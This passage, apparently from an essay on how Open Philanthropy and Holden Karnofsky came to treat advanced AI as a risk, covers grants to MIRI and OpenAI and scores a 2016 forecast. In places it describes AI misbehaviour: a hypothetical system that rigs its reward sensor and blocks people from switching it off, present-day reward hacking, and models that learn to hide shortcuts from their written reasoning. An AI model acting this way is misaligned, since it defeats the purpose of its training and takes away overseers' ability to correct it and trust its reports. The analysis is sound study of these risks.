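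Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools that making a tool safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe. He argued that a program that recommends plans has to search an enormous number of possibilities and then explain its choice to a person, and both steps can go wrong. A chess computer's true reason for moving a pawn, for example, is a tree of billions of positions. If the programmers instead reward explanations that people understand or like, the program may find explanations that manipulate them. He also denied that most software only gives advice. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because waiting for a human would take too long.

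Yudkowsky also questioned the 90% estimate, asking how Karnofsky could know in advance what 100 careful experts would miss, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. The question was fair, and Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for the number.

Tallinn, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky have turned out to be closer to the truth about tools and agents. By 2026, AI companies were selling agents that write and run software, browse the web and act through their users' accounts. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate planning from action, since a chatbot that only answers questions is close to his idea of a tool. But developers commonly turn such a model into an agent by adding a fairly simple program that carries out its suggestions and reports back the results. This is more or less Tallinn's master program, and it proved easy to build and tempting. The demand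 came not only from reckless people racing for power but also from ordinary customers who wanted work done for them.

The distinction still has some use, since a person who reviews each proposed action can prevent some harm. But it isn't a good reason to expect that advanced AI will remain a tool.

### What the experts' silence meant

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account posted in September 2016, Karnofsky wrote that his main reason for doubt had been the lack of endorsements, rather than his detailed arguments. He had assumed that any topic so important would have a community of qualified experts. Since hardly any experts supported the institute, he reasoned that they probably had strong arguments against it and weren't bothering to state them. His friends in technical fields often found the idea of tools intuitive, and he guessed that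 this was the missing argument.

He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, without having concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. In January 2014, his team started a shallow investigation and interviewed several AI researchers. By June he guessed that people were neglecting something useful, and he hoped to make AI a priority if this proved right.

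The biggest change came with *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, it got a lot of positive attention, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, agreed that aligning machines' goals with human values was a problem. The published criticisms didn't persuade Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his argument about tools.

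The team paused its investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, was planning a conference on the subject. Howie Lempel, who worked on catastrophic risks for the project, and Jacob Steinhardt, a scientific adviser, attended the conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Many prominent researchers then signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" to its view of AI when it ranked catastrophic risks that March.

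Karnofsky also learned more about the technology. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that useful programs with superhuman abilities mostly came from people working out the right method and writing it down. Deep learning and reinforcement learning work differently. In deep learning, a large network adjusts itself to data, and its designers often can't tell how it reaches its answers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. It now looked possible that agents would be easier to build than tools, and that nobody would be able to follow the agents' reasoning. He had known of both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely.

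In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he no longer saw any academic field as "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risks. The risks combined technical and social questions that fell outside every branch of computer science. His opinion had also improved of the effective altruism community, a movement of people trying to do as much good as possible, which had taken the issue seriously early on. MIRI had also improved its operations.

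He was right to stop treating experts' silence as evidence against the risk. Experts may be silent because they haven't thought about a question, and he had found some who hadn't. But much of the new evidence was also about how experts behaved. By his own account, he already knew the main arguments in *Superintelligence*, so he learned from the book's reception mainly that nobody had a decisive rebuttal ready. That is a good reason to investigate a risk, but weak evidence of how large the risk is. What he learned about reinforcement learning is stronger evidence, because it directly concerns the kind of AI people were likely to build.

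### The August 2015 report

The project published its case in August 2015 in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It described two main dangers.

The first risk was losing control of an advanced agent. In Bostrom's best-known example, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The problem is the goal its makers gave it, not a misunderstanding of what people want. The staff thought this exact scenario unlikely, but they took the general pattern seriously. Humans dominate other species largely through intelligence, so more intelligent machines might come to dominate humans. Researchers had also made much more progress in getting machines to acquire knowledge than in giving them appropriate goals. According to the notes in GiveWell's copy of the report, *Potential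 risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Russell had told the staff that teaching a machine through rewards might not help, because someone still has to define what earns a reward.

The second danger was deliberate misuse. Governments could use AI to analyze surveillance data, and attackers could use it against computer systems. An AI that managed a country's military strategy might destabilize nuclear deterrence, perhaps even before the AI was built, if a rival expected it. Amodei thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks. Open Philanthropy thought misuse could be as important as loss of control, although MIRI and similar groups had paid it much less attention.

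The staff acknowledged that they couldn't say when machines would match people at most jobs. In one survey, many researchers gave a 10% chance of this happening within ten years, but the staff had not vetted the estimates. They also thought specialized AI might change the world before general AI arrived, and tools might still come before agents. An AI with a flawed goal might tamper with its own reward signal and harm nobody. Progress from below human ability to far above it might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. The staff concluded that with stakes this high, a plausible risk was worth preparing for even under extreme uncertainty.

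One of the staff's arguments was weak because they would have drawn the same conclusion whichever way the facts turned out. They weren't sure whether the people who signed the open letter were worried about losing control of AI. If the signers were worried, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they weren't, they had signed without engaging with the question, which the staff also counted as a reason for concern.

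The claim that the cause was neglected had better support. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, and MIRI raised $1.24 million in 2014. Three other groups were too new to have figures, and most of these organizations also worked on other things or did little conventional machine learning research. Then Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, more than four times the combined annual budgets of the two established groups. Karnofsky worried that the cause had stopped being neglected just as he came to see its importance.

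Open Philanthropy thought it would be premature to advocate regulation, because people understood neither the risks nor the policy options well. It recognized that funding research might encourage bad rules anyway, but guessed that more careful thought about policy would make such rules less likely. It was more interested in technical work. Amodei and Steinhardt suggested helping machines learn human values, recognize when they might be wrong, cope with unfamiliar situations and make their decisions easier to understand.

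The project depended heavily on these two advisers. Amodei was a research scientist at the Silicon Valley AI laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. Both reviewed and approved parts of the text, and the section on misuse came largely from conversations with Amodei. The staff also published notes from interviews with three senior professors, including Russell. Amodei's support carries some weight because he wasn't convinced at first. In 2011 he told Tallinn that the institute's concepts might not apply at all to what actually happened.

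### The first AI grant

By then Open Philanthropy had already decided on its first large contribution, to a Future of Life Institute competition for research proposals. Musk was funding the competition with about $6 million. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Lempel and Amodei read the first-round applications and found that the institute would have to turn down several promising ones. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the review panel had judged among the strongest.

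Nearly 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in awards, so Open Philanthropy paid for roughly a sixth of the awarded money. The projects included ways for AI to learn people's preferences by watching them, a study of human control over autonomous weapons, and a policy center at Oxford and Cambridge. One award went to a researcher at MIRI, which Karnofsky had advised against supporting three years earlier.

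The extra money helped partly because Musk's had to go out evenly over three years, which made it hard to spend in full on shorter projects. GiveWell also wanted established academics to feel that applying had been worth their time, since this was the first formal competition in the field. The competition was only partly successful. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because the organizers had encouraged small budgets, and deep learning was somewhat underrepresented among the winners.

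GiveWell's staff had personal and professional ties to people working on AI risk. Muehlhauser had left MIRI and become a research analyst at GiveWell, and his successor at MIRI shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about Pascal's Mugging in 2010, now worked at GiveWell and took part in decisions about the grant. He was a friend and former coworker of Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition and later became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risks. GiveWell disclosed all of these ties when it published its reasons for the grant.

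## What case for AI did it publish in 2016, and how has it held up?

In May 2016, Karnofsky published two posts explaining why Open Philanthropy planned to make risks from advanced AI a major priority that year. The first discussed how soon very powerful AI might arrive, and the second discussed what might go wrong and what a funder could do about it.

### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the AI he had in mind by its effects on the world, and left aside whether it would think or feel as people do. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left a lot of room for judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which any one of these would satisfy:

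- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later widely credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its total wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- A technology centered on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that became advanced enough to be the main driver itself.

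He thought anything that fit the detailed definition would quite likely fit the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other. "Transformative AI" is a looser term than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might be transformative even if it were bad at most other things. The looser definition affects the forecast because it leaves more ways for transformative AI to arrive early.

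### How Karnofsky reached 10%

Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, by May 2036. He considered this view moderately robust, and the weaker view that the chance was at least 1% highly robust. By "robust" he meant that he expected a maximally thorough investigation to agree with him.

He first looked at surveys of experts. In the most useful one, published in 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines doing most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both inside his 20 years. But he gave the surveys little weight, because people seemed to answer without much thought. He also noted that respondents might be unusually enthusiastic about AI, and that they might be extrapolating from decades when the field had far fewer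 researchers and much less money, which would make their dates too late.

Recent progress impressed him more. In the ImageNet contest, where programs identify what is in a picture, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Errors on a standard speech transcription test fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Deep learning had contributed to all of these advances.

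The main question was whether this would continue. If every human ability needs its own specialized algorithm, researchers would have to make a very large number of separate discoveries. But if a few general methods cover most abilities, one to three more breakthroughs as broad as deep learning might be enough. Karnofsky thought findings from neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either possibility.

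To get further, he relied on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah, all close friends. With three other early-career researchers, they drew up a list of "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, or that anything on it required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the participants' estimates implied a chance of 10% or more.

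Some people had told Karnofsky to discount all this because AI researchers had raised false hopes before. He agreed that they had been too optimistic in at least one early period, and that he might well have believed them at the time. But a review by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser suggested that researchers had been fairly cautious since the 1970s. Karnofsky therefore discounted their views somewhat, as he would any enthusiasts' views, but not heavily.

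He also said this wasn't the Pascal's Mugging he had objected to in 2010, because his investigation could have come out the other way. He would have given a much lower probability if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had been more doubtful. He did give low probabilities for other technologies, such as a 5% or lower chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

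This answers the charge of Pascal's Mugging well, but it leaves the forecast dependent on a few private conversations. Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't expect to convince outsiders. He also wrote that he could find no solid justification for a figure below 10%, which doesn't by itself support a higher one. The surveys might have supported one, but he had already discounted them heavily. That left mainly the judgment of people he knew well and had chosen partly because they were willing to spend months on the question.

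### The case for making it a priority

In the second post, Open Philanthropy applied its usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but considered the cause important because of three kinds of risk.

Two of the three kinds of risk had appeared in the 2015 report: *misuse*, and *accidents* in which a system pursues a badly specified goal or fails to notice that its circumstances have changed. The third kind, *other risks*, came from the widespread use of AI, such as automation that left many people with worse jobs. Karnofsky was less likely to work on these because they would probably develop slowly and were unlikely to become global catastrophes.

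His example of an accident was a system that tampers with its own reward. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a program to play Atari games by rewarding it with the game score. A later system might act in the wider world and get its reward through a sensor. If it is good enough at learning, it may find that it can set the sensor to the maximum and then stop anyone from switching the system off or resetting the sensor. Formally, this is a correct solution to the problem its designers set. Finding this trick might also take a lot of knowledge of the world, so the system could look safe in every test and become dangerous only after its release.

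In 2015 the staff noted that an AI tampering with its reward might harm nobody. The danger in the 2016 example arises in the second step, when the system protects its reward from the people who want to correct it. Karnofsky's rough impression was still that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions.

Open Philanthropy argued that these risks were neglected because few organizations worked on them, and those organizations' staff seldom had much experience in mainstream AI research. Elon Musk, the largest earlier donor, had turned his attention to OpenAI, a new nonprofit AI laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

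Tractability had long been his biggest doubt, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and early technical work might be irrelevant by then. He changed his mind partly because of the 20-year forecast and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already work on, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward. Even if that work led nowhere, paying for it would increase the number of capable people thinking about the risks. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the program hard to judge, because a growing field can look like success even if no one in it is solving the problem.

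Open Philanthropy committed senior staff time before large sums. Staff time was scarcer than money, so this was the larger commitment, and few projects were ready to fund. Staff had asked 35 AI researchers outside their circle for a conversation, making a special effort to reach skeptics, and 25 had agreed. Most of the 25 were generally supportive, though few had thought much about the subject. A few prominent researchers whom the staff expected to be highly skeptical declined to talk, so the sample was probably more supportive than the field as a whole.

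Karnofsky listed his reservations at the end. He acknowledged that his forecast was debatable and that his friends and the effective altruism community might be an echo chamber. Publicity about the risks might also produce alarmist news coverage and then premature regulation. He also noted that AI companies might deal with the problem themselves, that catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent, and that planning for such a distant technology might be futile.

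### A grant to MIRI, with strong reservations

The program recommended about $11 million in grants in 2016, and Karnofsky wrote afterwards that it had no tangible impact to show yet. About half of the money, $5.56 million, went to start a center at the University of California, Berkeley. A much smaller grant to MIRI attracted more interest, because Karnofsky had refused to recommend the organization in 2012. MIRI (2016) announced in September that Open Philanthropy had given it $500,000 for the coming year, the largest grant it had received to date.

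Open Philanthropy made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". MIRI had chosen five of its best recent results, most of them about how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed them, though not all read every paper. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risks, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda behind the results. The staff considered the reviewed work roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the scenario that had made the cause a priority.

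Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant, partly because its staff weren't sure they were qualified to judge the research. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. It had also spent a lot of senior staff time on the review. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If that was true, the staff could learn very little from a bad review.

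Open Philanthropy thought there was a case for giving MIRI any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it, and expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the next grant came sooner, in October 2017, and was for $3.75 million over three years.

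### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a far larger grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. The grant was formally general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, but staff expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

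OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership instead. Its staff reasoned that if transformative AI came early, a laboratory at the front of the field would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. They also expected a close relationship to let them react to events they couldn't predict. They saw only two organizations, OpenAI and DeepMind, as clearly at the front of the field.

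Open Philanthropy disclosed considerable conflicts of interest. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI while also advising Open Philanthropy. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The judgment that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates rested largely on the views of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including these two. The disclosure let readers discount that judgment but didn't provide an independent one. Eight outside reviewers had assessed the MIRI grant, which was a sixtieth of the size. For OpenAI, the staff consulted other AI laboratories and safety organizations but described no comparable review.

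Hoffman (2017) attacked the deal a few weeks later in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Donors had pledged OpenAI about a billion dollars, and $30 million was about 3% of that. He argued that OpenAI wouldn't give up a board seat for so little unless it was also getting something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. He expected later donors and job seekers to see that one funder supported both OpenAI and its potential critics, and to mistake this for a consensus.

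Commenters replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and plenty of talent and didn't need anyone's endorsement. Others pointed out that it might have little of the pledged billion on hand. Hoffman answered that this made things worse. He argued that either the money mattered to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy was speeding up an organization he thought increased the danger, or it didn't matter, and OpenAI's gain from the deal was Open Philanthropy's visible support.

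The best reply is that OpenAI would probably have moved at least as fast without the grant. Moskovitz later wrote that there was effectively no chance OpenAI would have failed to start without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money, and created its for-profit company, earlier than it did in 2019. If he is right, the grant may have slowed OpenAI slightly. When Patel asked about the grant in *Holden Karnofsky*, a January 2023 podcast interview, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, and guessed that a company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He also stressed that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

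These replies address the money fairly well but the endorsement much less well, and they come from two people who made the decision. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. He added that any one director's effect is hard to show and that he wasn't sure what he could legally disclose. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the partnership led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, a question Open Philanthropy itself raised in 2017.

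A seat on OpenAI's board turned out to guarantee little. In November 2023 the directors, including the former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. The idea of gaining influence from inside has survived, though. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained in September 2026 that he was joining to help oversee safety. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

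### The accident case in late 2026

Something like the behavior in the reward-tampering example now happens in practice. AI companies train models partly by grading their work, and the models sometimes get good grades through shortcuts that don't do what the graders wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Penalizing a model for describing these shortcuts in its written reasoning can backfire, because the model may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

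This supports Karnofsky's claim that a system might satisfy the measure without serving its purpose, and that people might have trouble noticing. It falls well short of his full example, because a model that looks for an easier way to a good grade isn't resisting a shutdown. People disagree about how much further such behavior will go. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. That is much more pessimistic than Karnofsky's 2016 impression that precautions would probably be enough.

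### Scoring the forecast

A little over half of the 20 years has passed, and no AI system yet clearly meets the detailed definition of transformative AI. Many forecasters expect one soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the best human team working without AI.

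The researcher Ege Erdil is more skeptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. That median is later than Karnofsky's deadline, but full automation is a much stricter test than his, which requires only that AI be able to do half the world's paid work. AI better than every human expert would very probably count as transformative, so even Erdil's estimates imply at least about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036, twice Karnofsky's minimum.

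This agreement with later forecasts makes the 2016 forecast look sensible, but it doesn't show that the forecast was right. Karnofsky's "at least 10%" is also hard to score because it doesn't give a single probability. One common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If transformative AI arrives by May 2036, a forecast of exactly 10% would score 0.81 and one of 90% would score 0.01, though both are "at least 10%".

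If transformative AI doesn't arrive, that will hardly count against Karnofsky, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Its arrival would count much more strongly in his favor. Suppose he had given it exactly a 10% chance and a rival had given it exactly 1%. If it arrives, Karnofsky will have given the outcome ten times the probability his rival did. If it doesn't, the rival will have given the outcome 99% and Karnofsky 90%, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

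The definition adds to the difficulty. People may agree that AI can do half of all paid work, but they can confirm that it drove a new industrial revolution only in hindsight, perhaps decades later. The claims about robustness are even harder to check because they are about what a perfectly thorough investigation would have concluded, and nobody will ever do one.

The forecast was still useful to Open Philanthropy, which needed to know only whether the chance was high enough to justify the work. A minimum estimate was enough for that. But forecasters who want to learn from their mistakes need to predict things that happen sooner. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario published the year before and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, preliminary figures had raised that to about 75%. Karnofsky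 set no near-term milestones in 2016, so nobody could tell after five years whether AI was ahead of his forecast or behind it.
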